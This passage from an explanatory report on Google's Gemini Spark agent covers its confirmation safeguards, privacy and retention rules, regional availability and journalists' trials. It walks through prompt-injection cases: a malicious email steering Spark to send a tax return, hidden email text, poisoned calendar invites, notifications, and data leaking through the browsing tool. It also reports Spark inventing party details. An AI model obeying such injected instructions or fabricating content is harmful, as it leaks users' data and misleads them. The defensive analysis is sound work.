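Confirmation is the most useful of Google's safeguards against the furniture email, because it can work even after the model has made a mistake. Google's help page, as it stood in October, set out these rules:

| What Spark does | Does it ask first? |
|---|---|
| Reads emails, files or calendar entries | Not listed |
| Runs code on the remote computer | Not listed |
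| Changes the user's data | Yes, as a general rule |
| Changes private items in Google Tasks in bulk | No |
| Edits shared documents, spreadsheets or presentations | Yes, the user reviews the planned edits |
| Sends a message | Yes |
| Starts a browsing task | Yes, the user reviews a plan |
| Submits a web form | Yes |
| Uses "Sign in with Google" | Yes |
| Makes a purchase | Yes |

Because Google Tasks is an exception, a malicious email might get Spark to delete someone's entire to-do list without pausing. That would be annoying, but the attacker would gain little from it. It is more worrying that no rule covers running code, because Google itself warns about harmful commands.

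Confirmation probably depends on the model's judgement for some actions but not others. Gmail has a specific function for sending a message, so the harness could pause every time the model requests it. On a website, a button labeled "Continue" might open another page or place an order, and the model, or another system, has to interpret the page to know which. Confirmation is therefore likely to be more reliable in Gmail than on an unfamiliar website, though Google doesn't say which confirmations the harness enforces.

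The strongest version of this safeguard is the Google Pay checkout from November. Google's release notes, as reproduced by Releasebot, say that Spark sends an itemized summary and the user must approve the purchase with one tap on their device. A malicious email can't unlock the user's phone. The checkout also uses a single-use virtual card, so a dishonest shop would not get a card number it could charge again.

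Confirmation also depends on the user's attention. Someone who has approved 40 harmless requests this month may not read the next one carefully. The "Always allow" option that Owen described would remove the confirmation step for actions the user has marked as routine.

### The other four safeguards

Google also says Spark can recognize and refuse prohibited tasks. These are requests that could be harmful or fall outside its intended purpose, including some that violate Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. This safeguard depends on judgement by the main model or a separate filter. It would help against an email with instructions to write malware, but less against the furniture email. Many people send tax returns to their accountants, so the request looks harmless unless Spark identifies who made it.

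Another safeguard is handing control of the browser to the user. Google says Gemini "may pause" and ask the user to enter a password or payment details. The model probably has to recognize when to do this, but even if it fails to, Spark can't enter a password it doesn't have. This doesn't help on sites where the browser has kept the user's login.

Spark also shows its plan, its progress and the apps and files it has used, though this doesn't block any action by itself. In the example, the tax return should appear in the list of files, and a user who was watching could press Stop. One who checked after landing would at least learn that Spark had opened the file. The list is probably more trustworthy than the plan, because the harness can record which files it fetched, while the model writes the plan and might leave something out.

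The last safeguard restricts browsing to websites and actions that are relevant to the task. Software outside the model could enforce this strictly by blocking every site that isn't on a list. But Google says Gemini chooses the sites, and doesn't explain whether it can add more after Spark starts reading untrusted text. If it can, an attacker may be able to persuade it to add one. Fixing the list beforehand would prevent a malicious email from doing this.

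Some of Spark's other limits don't depend on the model's judgement. Spark can't use Gmail if the user has left that connection off, and a hard spending cap should apply even if the model tries to spend more. The isolated virtual machine can keep harmful code away from the user's laptop and from other customers, but it can't protect a tax return that the harness has already given to the model.

Google is also developing a check on the actions that agents propose. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* that Google launched a preview for companies on 20 November. The check runs outside the agent's code, through the Agent Gateway. It tests each proposed action against the company's written rules and the user's original request, and the action must pass both tests.

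This seems well suited to the furniture email, because sending a tax return to a stranger clearly doesn't match a request for a weekly summary. But the judge is a language model that sees the conversation so far. If that includes the malicious email, the attacker may be able to mislead the judge as well as the agent. Faisal describes a feature of Google's enterprise platform and doesn't mention consumer Spark.

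### The promise to ask and the warning that Spark may not

In May, Google said that Spark was designed to ask before high-stakes actions. Shortly before the launch, Android Authority reported on a leaked set-up screen. In a sentence from that screen quoted by Nokiapoweruser, Google said that Spark was designed to ask for permission before sensitive actions, but warned that it "may do things like share your info or make purchases without asking".

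Someone who read only the announcement would expect Spark to ask, and would miss the warning on the set-up screen that it might not. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because "designed to" is not a guarantee.

The warning about purchases is odd because Spark couldn't pay for anything until November. Google may have written it with later features in mind, or may have worried about a mistaken click on a shopping site that had the user's card on file. It may also have changed the wording before release.

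The warning about sharing information describes something closer to normal operation. Once the user approves a browsing task, Gemini can give websites the user's name, contact details, files and preferences. Google doesn't promise a separate confirmation for each detail, although submitting a form should trigger one.

Google's wording was firmer by November. According to its release notes, Spark makes no purchase without the user's approval, and when someone starts a task by text, it "always pauses" before major actions such as sending or booking. The stronger wording is plausible for Google Pay because the user approves payments on the device. Google doesn't explain what, if anything, changed in how Spark sends messages between "designed to" and "always".

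### Supervising a job that runs unattended

Google says on its Spark help page that "your active supervision is the most important way to protect against risk". Yet it markets the agent as one that nobody has to watch, saying in the May announcement that handing work to Spark would leave people free to be "more present for what matters most".

It also warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline. Someone who is asleep or on a plane can't press the Stop button or take control of the browser.

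Google advises against scheduling tasks that use sensitive information or perform sensitive actions. But one of its launch examples was a monthly check of credit card statements, which most people would consider sensitive, and in November it suggested forwarding emails to sort out medical bills. Google also tells users to be "extra watchful" when Spark uses connected apps such as Google Workspace. To follow this advice, a user would have to watch Spark prepare the Monday Brief every week, which would take up most of the time the brief saves.

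Confirmations are the obvious way to reconcile the two positions. The user doesn't have to watch every step if Spark reliably stops and waits for approval before doing anything harmful. This protects the tax return if the attacker tries to have Spark email it. Confirmations work less well when the harmful action isn't on Google's list or Spark doesn't recognize it.

How much supervision a job needs therefore depends on what Spark can do during it. Writing a summary that stays in the user's account is one of the safer jobs to leave unsupervised, provided the user reads it with some suspicion. A job that reads strangers' emails and then sends replies is much riskier, so the user should leave the confirmation for sending switched on. They could also ask for drafts only, but a plain-language request is not a technical restriction, so an injected instruction could override it.

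### Filters and training behind the scenes

Google has defenses beyond the five safeguards on Spark's help page. In June 2025, it described a layered approach for Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app that combined training the model to resist attacks, separate models that look for malicious instructions, and protections in the surrounding system. These layers date from Gemini 2.5, and Google's help pages don't include an equivalent account for Spark.

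According to The Hacker News (2025), one layer of defense uses classifiers to filter out malicious instructions. Another, called spotlighting, inserts special markers into untrusted text, such as an email, to steer the model away from following instructions inside it. The markers partly restore the boundary between the user's request and the material to process, but the model can still follow the hidden instructions despite them.

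Other layers of defense don't rely on the model to recognize an attack. Google removes web addresses that its Safe Browsing service considers suspicious, and blocks images from outside addresses. Loading an image sends a request to the server that hosts it, and the address in that request can carry stolen data. Software can block the image even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (May 2025) announced a white paper on this work and called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family yet. Its example, an agent asked to summarize a user's latest emails, is nearly the same as the Monday Brief. Google also built a system that automatically attacks its own AI products to measure how vulnerable they are. The system can try far more variations of an attack than a person could, and Google can rerun it whenever the defenses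 change.

Even a small failure rate matters at Spark's scale. If Google's defenses stopped 99.9% of malicious emails and an attacker sent one to each of a million users, about 1,000 would get through. Google gives no such rate for Spark in its help pages or launch posts, so these figures are hypothetical.

### Attacks on other Gemini products

Security researchers have repeatedly misled Gemini with hidden instructions. The studies below tested Gemini products other than Spark, and Google has since fixed most of the flaws.

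One of the simplest attacks used white text on a white background in an email. Marco Figueroa of 0DIN, a group that investigates AI security flaws, demonstrated it on Gemini for Google Workspace, according to TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries*. The recipient couldn't see the text, but Gemini's summary included a fabricated security alert. At the time, neither Google nor 0DIN had seen a verified case of its use against real users. This test is probably the closest of these to Spark's everyday work, because the Monday Brief produces the same kind of summary.

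In 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need*, a study of attacks that placed instructions in calendar invitations, email subjects and the names of shared files. When Gemini read these instructions while helping its user, they could affect the rest of that session and trigger a harmful action, even if the user didn't open an attachment or click a link. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reported that Google had fixed the flaw, and that Andy Wen, a security director for Workspace, said no one had exploited it before the fix.

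SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) described another calendar attack the following January. The security company Miggo put instructions in the description of an invitation. Gemini reads these descriptions to answer ordinary questions about a user's schedule. Miggo found that an attacker could use this to get around the calendar's privacy controls and obtain information about meetings. Google has mitigated this flaw too, but its similarity to the earlier one suggests that the first fix didn't solve the general problem.

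A flaw in Gemini's browsing tool let data leave without the user noticing. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that researchers at the security company Tenable got the tool to send private data to a server an attacker controlled. The tool sent the data in the background, so nothing unusual appeared in Gemini's answer. This matters for Spark, which does most of its work in the background. According to OffSeq's *Researchers Disclose Google Gemini AI Flaws Allowing Prompt Injection and Cloud Exploits*, Google has patched this flaw and two others that Tenable found, including one in which attackers planted instructions in the logs that Gemini Cloud Assist reads.

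Companies faced a similar problem with GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise. Noma, a security company, wrote that Google's fix addressed the confusion between instructions and content when Gemini retrieves documents. But SC Media quoted a researcher who said Google had not disclosed the technical details. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the fix solved the underlying problem or only blocked the known attack.

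The most recent of these attacks became public about two weeks after Google announced Spark. On 4 June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that prompt injection also worked through notifications on Android phones. According to Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini*, the malicious text could arrive through any messaging app, and researchers got past several layers of filters by combining techniques. Gemini then carried out actions the user had not authorized.

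Google has fixed both the notification flaw and the earlier calendar flaw, according to OffSeq's *Prompt attacks on the Gemini AI-assistant and Google Workspace with Gemini*. OffSeq also suggests turning off notification previews and withdrawing Gemini's access to services it doesn't need. The second suggestion is useful for Spark too, since someone who only wants a weekly summary of their email doesn't need to connect Dropbox or an accounting program.

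These studies show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed against Spark. Spark has run on a newer model since November, and its confirmations might have stopped some of the attacks. But it can do more damage than a tool that only summarizes email, because it can also edit files, use websites and make purchases. Researchers have repeatedly found new routes for attacks, so the latest fix may not be the last one needed.

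### Willison's warning and Google's answer

The day after Google announced Spark, Willison, the software developer who questioned what "Antigravity" meant, wrote that the best information he could find on how it would handle prompt injection was Kurian's post for Google Cloud customers. He hoped Google had made the protections "bullet-proof", because people would give Spark so much sensitive data. Otherwise, he wrote, it could be a top candidate for the "challenger disaster" of agent security that had not yet happened.

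He was referring to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. NASA had seen damage to the seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights but kept flying because those flights had ended safely. The comparison suggests that an agent could handle private email for months without a serious incident, and that people could mistake this for proof that it was secure.

Willison hadn't tried Spark, which wasn't yet available to the public, so he was warning about its design rather than reporting a test result. The passage he quoted also described Google's protections for companies. Of these, only the data loss prevention rules seem likely to stop the furniture email, by detecting the tax return as it is being sent. Google doesn't list those rules among the safeguards on Spark's consumer help page.

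Google has since responded to the general concern, though not to Willison directly. When it connected Spark to Chrome in July, it said that the agent could use people's logged-in accounts "while protecting against threats like prompt injection". On its help page, Google is more cautious and says that its safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks", which falls short of the bullet-proof protection Willison hoped for. The help page is the better guide because it is consistent with the research on other Gemini products.

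## What happens to a card statement Spark reads, and where Spark is not offered

Suppose a bank emails a credit card statement with 40 charges on it as a PDF. To run the monthly fee check that Google suggested in May, Spark finds the PDF in Gmail, compares it with last month's and reports one new charge, $14.99 for a streaming service. The other 39 charges, which Spark also reads, might include a pharmacy, a therapist and a donation to a political party.

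The rules for this data are in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated on 13 October, and in the company's answers to privacy questions, updated on 26 October. Work and school accounts may have different terms.

### Where copies and summaries remain

Google collects the user's request, Spark's answer, information from connected apps, and the steps Spark takes, including the model's "thinking steps". When Spark reads a card statement, its answer may name only a streaming service, while the record of its steps may also include charges from a pharmacy and a therapist. Google doesn't say how much of a document these records reproduce.

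Most of this goes into Gemini Apps activity, the saved history of a person's Gemini use. By default, Google deletes it after 18 months, so a monthly check would build up about 18 reports before the oldest was deleted. Users can change the period to 3 or 36 months, or keep everything indefinitely.

Information from the statement can also end up elsewhere:

| Place | What it may contain | How long it stays | How to remove it |
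|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | The original email and PDF | Until the user deletes it | Delete the email |
| Gemini Apps activity | The request, the answer and related records | 18 months by default | Delete the activity |
| Chats that human reviewers have read | Whatever the chat contained | Up to three years | The user can't |
| Remote computer | Files and code from the comparison | No period given | Delete it in the Task settings, or turn Spark off |
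| Gemini's memory | Facts about the user, such as a subscription | No period given | Edit the memory summary and delete the chat |
| Google Drive | Any spreadsheet of fees that Spark made | Until the user deletes it | Delete the file |
| Outside services | Anything Spark sent them | Depends on the service | Ask the service |

Google keeps some other data for longer. It stores information about how often someone uses Gemini until they delete their Google account, and it may keep some records for security, fraud prevention or legal reasons.

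Many banks email a notice that the statement is ready instead of attaching it, so Spark would have to open the bank's website. If Spark uses the remote browser, Google can collect screen captures, other page content and sign-in cookies. If it uses the user's own Chrome, Google logs page content to the account "temporarily" and doesn't show it in Gemini Apps activity. Google doesn't say how long "temporarily" is.

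### Who may see the statement

Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of Gemini chats. They judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside company, but the chat may still contain a name or address that Spark copied from the card statement into its answer.

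Deleting the chat later doesn't remove a copy that a reviewer has already read. If someone reviewed the January 2027 report that month and the user deleted the chat the next day, the reviewed copy could remain until about January 2030.

Google advises people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This advice is much harder to follow with Spark than with a chatbot, because the user types a harmless request and the agent fetches the confidential document itself.

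Spark may also give details to other companies. If the user asks it to cancel the streaming subscription, it will probably have to give the service a name and an email address. Google says Gemini shares the information that a task needs, but warns in the same notice that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly".

### Whether Google trains its models on it

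While the Keep Activity setting is on, Google uses a person's chats and uploads to improve its services, including by training generative AI models. This activity includes Spark's task threads. If a person starts a task by voice, Google also uses the transcript, but it doesn't train on the recording by default.

Google treats connected Workspace content differently. Google's June help page, *About personalization with Connected Apps*, says the company does not train generative AI models directly on a person's Gmail inbox, Drive or Calendar. But it does train them on "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" from relevant emails and files, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini*.

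So Google shouldn't train a model on the PDF in Gmail, but it may train one on Spark's sentence about the $14.99 charge and on any lines Spark extracted from the statement to write it. If the user asks for a table of all 40 charges, the answer will contain almost the whole statement, so the promise about the inbox will protect very little of it. Asking only for new charges should put less of the statement into the chat, though the record of Spark's steps may still contain more of it.

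Google makes a similar promise about Personal Intelligence, Gemini's personalization feature. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says that Google doesn't train directly on the user's Gmail inbox or Google Photos library, but does train on "limited info", such as specific prompts. The feature affects privacy mainly by letting Gemini combine information from several apps. Gemini might connect the streaming charge with a welcome email and the user's YouTube history, and infer that they signed up to watch football.

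Google says it aims to keep Gemini from making "proactive assumptions" about sensitive matters such as health, although Gemini will discuss them if the user asks. A payment to a therapist therefore shouldn't lead Gemini to bring up the user's mental health. This commitment covers what Gemini says to the user, not whether the payment is kept in stored activity or used as training data.

Someone who uploads the statement by hand may get less protection from training than someone who connects Gmail. The upload is part of the activity that Google can use for training, and Google's promise not to train directly on the inbox doesn't cover it. The same applies to a photo of a paper statement, even one shared from Google Photos.

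### The setting that stops training also disconnects Gmail

Turning off Keep Activity stops Google from training its models on future chats, unless the user sends feedback. It also prevents Gemini from using Google Workspace and Spark from using its remote browser or remote computer. A user who wants Spark to check emailed statements every month therefore can't opt out of training.

Each setting is optional, but the job needs both Gmail and Keep Activity. This is the most important limit on the user's control, and users could easily miss it if they only glance at the settings. Google hasn't explained why an agent that reads email must also save its activity for other uses. Google could presumably save the task threads, which Spark needs to continue a job, without training models on them.

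A user can instead have Gemini check a card statement by uploading the PDF to an ordinary chat with Keep Activity off, or to a temporary chat. Google keeps these chats for 72 hours and doesn't use them to train its models, but the user has to remember to upload the statement every month.

They should also avoid rating the answer. If a user sends feedback with Keep Activity off, Google can collect the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files. It may use this material to develop its AI and can keep it for up to three years.

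Even with Keep Activity off, human reviewers may see chats for safety and security reasons. Google also says Gemini's settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymized data for improving its services.

### Whether the statement affects advertisements

Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, so the $14.99 charge in Spark's report shouldn't lead to ads for a rival streaming service. Google says it will tell people clearly if this changes, and that it doesn't sell personal information.

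The promise is about chats, however, and Spark uses other Google services that have their own rules. If Spark searches Google for a cheaper streaming plan, Search may save that activity under its own policy. Google doesn't say in the notice whether it treats the agent's searches as the user's own when it chooses ads. A worried user could check their Search history after Spark's first run.

### Turning Spark off and deleting the data

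Turning Spark off clears the remote browser and remote computer and ends Spark's access to connected folders on a Mac. But it leaves any card statement reports and any fee spreadsheet in the task threads, and only pauses the monthly schedule.

When a user turns Spark back on, it automatically resumes paused tasks and schedules. Someone who turned it off in January and back on in April to plan a holiday might find it checking their card statements again. Deleting the schedule first prevents this.

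Turning Keep Activity back on similarly restores Gemini's access to the apps the user had connected before, so Gmail may become available again without the user choosing to reconnect it. Turning the setting off also does not affect the data in the remote browser or on the remote computer.

To remove as much as possible, the user would need to:

1. Delete the schedule for the monthly check.
2. Delete the task's history in Gemini Apps activity.
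3. Open the memory summary, or ask Gemini "What do you know about me?", and remove anything that came from the statement.
4. Disconnect Google Workspace in the Connected Apps settings.
5. Turn Spark off.
6. Delete any spreadsheet of fees in Drive.

Doing only part of this can leave the information available to Gemini. Google warns on a help page about Personal Intelligence that Gemini might find the statement again if the user deletes the chats but leaves Gmail connected. If they delete the email but keep the chats, Spark's report remains, and Gemini may take days to reflect the deletion. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete anything from the activity.

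These steps can't remove the copies that reviewers have read or the information that Spark has sent to other companies.

### Whether Spark reads email "indiscriminately"

Google's claim that Gemini "does not read your emails indiscriminately" is fairly accurate for the card check. Spark can search for messages from the bank with "statement" in the subject line, which should return about 12 emails a year. The check doesn't obviously require Spark to open anything else, unless it looks for receipts to explain an unfamiliar charge.

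It is less convincing for the Monday Brief, in which the user tells Gemini to "scan my inbox and review my emails from the past week". For someone who receives 200 emails a week, Spark would have to review about 10,400 a year, including any medical results or family arguments.

Spark might reject many of these from the sender and subject alone, but it would probably have to read widely to write a good summary.

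The statement is therefore true if "indiscriminately" means without an instruction from the user, but misleading if readers take it to mean that Spark opens only a few relevant emails. The user's direction also weakens over time, because they give the instruction once, and a year later Spark may be reading messages on subjects they never considered when they set up the schedule.

How often Spark checks depends partly on the account. Kowalski (2026), in *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries*, reports that schedules on free accounts can run at most once a day, whereas subscribers have been able to set hourly ones. An event-based Gmail monitor has to compare every new message with its filter. Gmail could do this without passing the messages to the language model, as it does with ordinary filters, but Google hasn't said whether it does.

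People who email a Spark user have no say in how Spark handles their messages. Google acknowledges in its notes on European law that it processes other people's personal data when, for example, a user asks for a summary of an email from a named contact. A friend who writes about an illness may not know that an agent will summarize the message.

### What privacy critics object to

PC Gamer objects that the promise about the inbox matters less than it sounds, because Google can train on what Gemini extracts from the inbox. "No inbox is really an island", it wrote. The card example supports this, because the PDF is only a container for the list of charges, which most people want to keep private.

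Google says it needs the summaries and excerpts to make Gemini's responses relevant and of high quality. This is plausible, since a model that often misreads statements could improve by learning from its mistakes. But the data's usefulness to Google doesn't explain why someone who wants the agent can't refuse this use of their data.

Techlicious, a consumer technology site, finds Google's distinction hard to grasp and worries about bugs and deliberate violations. It cites a chatbot flaw, found by Microsoft, that could let attackers learn about people's conversations. The flaw wasn't specific to Gemini, but the general worry is reasonable because each extra copy of a statement could leak.

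Under the October notice, Google saves users' activity for 18 months by default, and this can include details from connected apps. Techlicious is therefore too generous to Google when it describes the company's position as keeping none of people's details and learning only how well the interaction worked.

The bluntest criticism comes from Tuta, which sells a rival email service. Tuta's *How to disable Gemini on Android* accuses Google of turning on "smart features" without people's consent and so allowing Gemini to scan their Gmail. The complaint is about Gemini and Gmail generally, and it is weaker against Spark because Spark's app connections are off by default. However, a person who connected Gmail to Gemini long ago may not realize that Spark can use the same connection.

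### Europe and Nigeria

In late October, Spark was still unavailable in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, according to Google's help page. These were the four places Google left out of Spark's July expansion.

Most of these exclusions still held in early December, after the agent became free in 190 countries. Kowalski listed the UK and the EU as excluded. Kárník (2026) reported on 5 December, in *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích*, that Czechia and the rest of the European Economic Area were still waiting. Simons wrote more broadly that the agent wasn't available in Europe, which presumably includes Switzerland. He didn't mention Nigeria, so Nigeria may or may not be among the 184 markets Google added that week.

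Google has not given a reason, and no regulator appears to have given one or announced that it was blocking Spark. Woodward said he hoped to enable Europe next, which suggests that Google sees the obstacle as temporary.

Simons attributes the absence to privacy regulations, but he writes "ostensibly" and cites no statement from Google, so this is conjecture. It is plausible, because Spark combines sensitive data from many sources and can act on it. But Google already offers the Gemini chatbot in Europe and has published its legal grounds for processing Gemini data there. Those grounds cover requests that retrieve information from Workspace, and Google cites its "legitimate interests" as the basis for using Gemini data to improve its AI. If privacy law is the reason, the problem is probably something Spark adds, such as working unattended or sharing data with other companies.

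Competition law is another possible explanation. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (The Next Web, 2026) connects Spark's absence from Europe with a settlement between Google and the European Commission, which followed proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. Google must let rival assistants on Android reach functionality comparable to its own by July 2027. The Next Web argues that rivals can't be measured against an agent that Google doesn't sell in Europe.

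This would give Google a motive to wait, but the evidence is circumstantial. The settlement is about Android, while Google has also withheld Spark on the web and on Macs. An EU settlement also doesn't explain why Google excluded Nigeria, the UK and Switzerland. The timing is less striking than the article's introduction suggests, since the July 2027 deadline was about ten months away, not "weeks", when TNW published the article in September.

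TNW contrasts Google's silence with Apple's explanation for keeping its rebuilt Siri out of the EU. Apple blamed demands that it give rival assistants the same access to its system as Siri, after the Commission rejected all its proposals, including an 18-month rollout. Apple's explanation is self-interested, but customers can at least learn from it what the dispute is about.

Google's earlier expansion of Personal Intelligence, in April, may offer a better clue. It left out the same four places and South Korea, according to *Gemini’s smartest feature expands globally, but not everywhere* (2026). Spark can use Personal Intelligence, so one unresolved problem could be delaying both. This is also a guess, and the two lists differ on South Korea, where Spark is available.

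Europeans can subscribe to the same Google AI plans, but they don't get Spark. TNW pointed out in September that they paid the same prices as subscribers elsewhere. Since the free release, Spark has been available at no charge in Canada but not in Germany, even on the most expensive plan.

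## What reviewers found when they gave Spark jobs

Five journalists published detailed trials of Spark between the end of May and the end of August 2026. They described about 19 jobs in total, from averaging a family's grocery bills to finding a cheap television. Spark finished nearly all of them, and those with a reported time took minutes. Reviewers found something wrong or missing in eight of the jobs.

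### Google's stage demonstration, repeated at home

Woodward had shown Spark doing three sets of jobs on stage at I/O. In the last week of May, Peters (2026) gave Spark his own versions of those jobs for The Verge article *Gemini's new AI agent is about as good as Google's demo*. Google gave him free access to Spark, which was then available only with AI Ultra.

He first asked Spark for an email to his wife with the family's average monthly grocery spending in 2026. He didn't give her name, and the budget spreadsheet's file name didn't include "budget". Spark found her name and the spreadsheet, averaged the monthly totals and wrote a draft in Gmail, with a sign-off the couple use only with each other. The average included May, which wasn't over. That would make it a little too low, and someone who hadn't looked at the spreadsheet might not notice.

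Spark did a bad job of helping Peters plan a block party. It filled a table with made-up details of who was bringing what, drafted an email about a sign-up sheet that didn't exist, and produced ugly slides about city permits. Peters wasn't really planning a party, so Spark had little to work with, but it could have left blanks. When he asked for the missing sheet, Spark took a few minutes to create one and add the link to the draft email.

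The last request combined three jobs, and Spark finished them about four minutes after Peters refused to let it see his contacts:

- It added a reminder to his calendar for the right day of each month before his wife's birthday. He had asked for hot pink and got "flamingo", which he accepted.
- It drafted an email to his family about the latest season of *Taskmaster*, a TV show. The episode title was correct, but the link led to a trailer, and Spark left his wife off the list of recipients.
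- It wrote a checklist for getting their toddler ready for preschool, but said it couldn't give his wife access to the document.

Peters had to step in only a few times, but he kept watching Spark and checking its notifications. For him, this defeated much of the purpose of an assistant that works in the background.

### Six household jobs

TechCrunch's *I put Google’s 24/7 AI assistant Gemini Spark to work* (30 May 2026) is the most useful of the early trials because the reviewer chose ordinary errands and followed up on the results. It was also based on early access.

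| Job | What Spark did well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find deals for a drugstore trip | Matched products to sales and coupons | One promo code was invalid |
| Write a packing list for a day trip | Allowed for the weather and noted that the event banned dogs | It couldn't save the list in Google Keep |
| Find summer activities for a teenager nearby | Matched her interests and gave distances | It left out dates and costs, which the reviewer had forgotten to request |
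| Pick the top five newsletter articles every Friday | Made good choices and explained them | It picked four, and the link stopped at a redirect page |
| List local events every Friday | Found one the reviewer would have missed | Nothing reported |
| Watch for a price drop on an eye cream | Set up a recurring check | It planned to check only every two weeks |

None of these faults is serious, but most are easy to miss. The promo code looked fine until the reviewer tried it. The eye cream check would seem to be working even while it missed sales. A check every 14 days has a 29% chance of catching a four-day sale that starts at random.

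Three of the six jobs were recurring, the kind of work that most distinguishes Spark from a chatbot. But the review came out after their first runs, so it can't show whether the newsletter summary was still good in its tenth week or whether Spark ever found a cheaper eye cream.

### A weekend in Hershey

David Pierce, also of The Verge, asked Spark to plan a July weekend in Hershey, Pennsylvania, for two adults, two children and a dog. He deliberately didn't mention his concert tickets for the Saturday night. AIChief's *Gemini Spark: The AI That Impressed and Terrified Me Most* retells his review.

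A few minutes later Spark produced a Google Doc of several thousand words. It had found the concert anyway and learned that the tickets included parking. It gave driving directions from Pierce's home, listed hotels with their pet fees, and noted that the younger child could enter the amusement park free. It also used the dog's name, which AInauten's *As AI gets better, it reveals an empty promise* confirms. When Pierce added that his parents were coming to babysit, Spark switched from a hotel to an Airbnb. He found this unsettling as well as impressive.

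Spark then emailed the plan to his wife in a tone better suited to a colleague. Google had promised a confirmation before the email went out. AIChief's retelling doesn't mention one, though Pierce may have given it.

Spark couldn't book the Airbnb. It reached the website but reported that Airbnb's security policies prevented it from logging in, paying or completing the booking, and it gave Pierce some available listings instead. Spark couldn't yet use the customer's own Chrome, and no reviewer has reported retrying the booking since.

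Pierce also had Spark suggest email subscriptions to cancel and search his documents for unfinished tasks, and it did both well.

### A television, a day out and a library card

TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI* is the most enthusiastic of the five reviews. Eric Hal Schwartz published it on 5 August, six days after Google connected Spark to Chrome. By then the agent was available with AI Pro as well as Ultra.

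One reviewer asked Spark to find a good deal on a 65-inch television at Amazon, Best Buy, Costco or Walmart, including any promo codes. Spark visited the websites, put its choice in the cart and stopped before paying. It also filled in a library card application for his child and stopped before submitting it. For a day out with two toddlers, it compared opening hours and travel times, wrote a schedule, found a restaurant and prepared to buy museum tickets.

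Schwartz reports no errors, but he gives no times or prices and doesn't say whether he looked for a cheaper television himself. Spark may have missed a better deal, as it did with the drugstore code. It's also unclear whether he approved the restaurant reservation before Spark made it. He writes first that Spark reserved a table, then that it asked him to approve "the bookings".

He adds that Spark can browse "even if you close your browser". This can only be true of the remote browser, because Google says Spark can't use Chrome unless Chrome is running.

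### A defective mattress, and Perplexity's agent

On 29 August, Android Authority's *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant* (2026) compared Spark with Perplexity Computer, an agent from the AI search company Perplexity. By then, Spark was running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, so Google had upgraded the model at least once since the May trials.

The reviewer needed to complain to Amazon about a defective mattress, a job he thought would take him at least 15 minutes. Given only the product name, Spark found the order in Gmail and a customer support address, then drafted the complaint. He read it over and sent it.

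On other jobs, Spark let "a few defects" through, and he had to check its work in other Google apps and ask for corrections. He thought Perplexity Computer was much better at checking its own results. Perplexity Computer can also pass each part of a job to whichever company's model suits it best, while Spark uses only Google's models.

This is an informed opinion from someone who used both products extensively, but it isn't a test. He doesn't describe giving them the same job or count the defects in either.

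### Trials since the free release

There is little independent evidence about the November version. Schwartz (2026), in *Forget asking Gemini how to do something*, returned to the product on 20 November with five everyday jobs for it. A week later, Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, tested a different feature, which operates the apps on a Pixel phone. He had Gemini shop for groceries, order food and book rides, and found it imperfect but "quite futuristic".

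The fullest accounts of phone calls and payments are still Woodward's own examples.

### How much 19 jobs can show

In the table below, a result counts as clean if the reviewer reported nothing that needed correcting. Some cases are debatable, such as the activity list without dates.

| Trial | Jobs | Clean | Usable, with a fault or gap | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
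| TechCrunch | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Pierce | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| TechRadar | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Android Authority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

Spark produced clean results in 10 of 19 jobs, or 53%. Even a random sample of that size would leave the true rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 73%. These jobs weren't a random sample, because Peters copied jobs that Google had chosen for a demonstration, and Android Authority described in detail only a job that went well.

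The differences between the trials probably come as much from the reviewers as from Spark. TechCrunch's reviewer tried the promo code, clicked the link and counted the articles, and found faults in five of six jobs. Schwartz reports no such checks and found no faults, so the real rate of clean results may be lower than 53%.

The reviewers' Google accounts also differ from most people's. Peters has used Google for about two decades, so Spark had a lot of email and documents to draw on. Someone who keeps a paper calendar and uses another company's email would probably get much less personal results.

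Google has also changed Spark since these reviews. *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you and is faster* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google sped it up in July, so Peters' four minutes may be out of date. Google has also added Google Keep, the omission that most annoyed TechCrunch's reviewer. The same reviewer wanted restaurant bookings, texting and a button called "Tasks" instead of "Spark". Google began connecting OpenTable on 1 July and roughly met the requests for texting and a renamed button in the autumn. Sharing a document may still be a problem, since it wasn't on Google's August list of what Spark could do in Drive.

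No one appears to have published a controlled test of Spark. The benchmark scores for its models come from different jobs, run in different software. For a proper test, testers might set up several identical accounts with invented emails and files, give Spark the same 100 jobs in each, and have graders check the results without knowing which agent produced them. Some jobs would have to run for months, and some of the emails should contain hidden instructions to test for prompt injection, which none of the five reviewers reports doing.

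### How Spark compares with other agents

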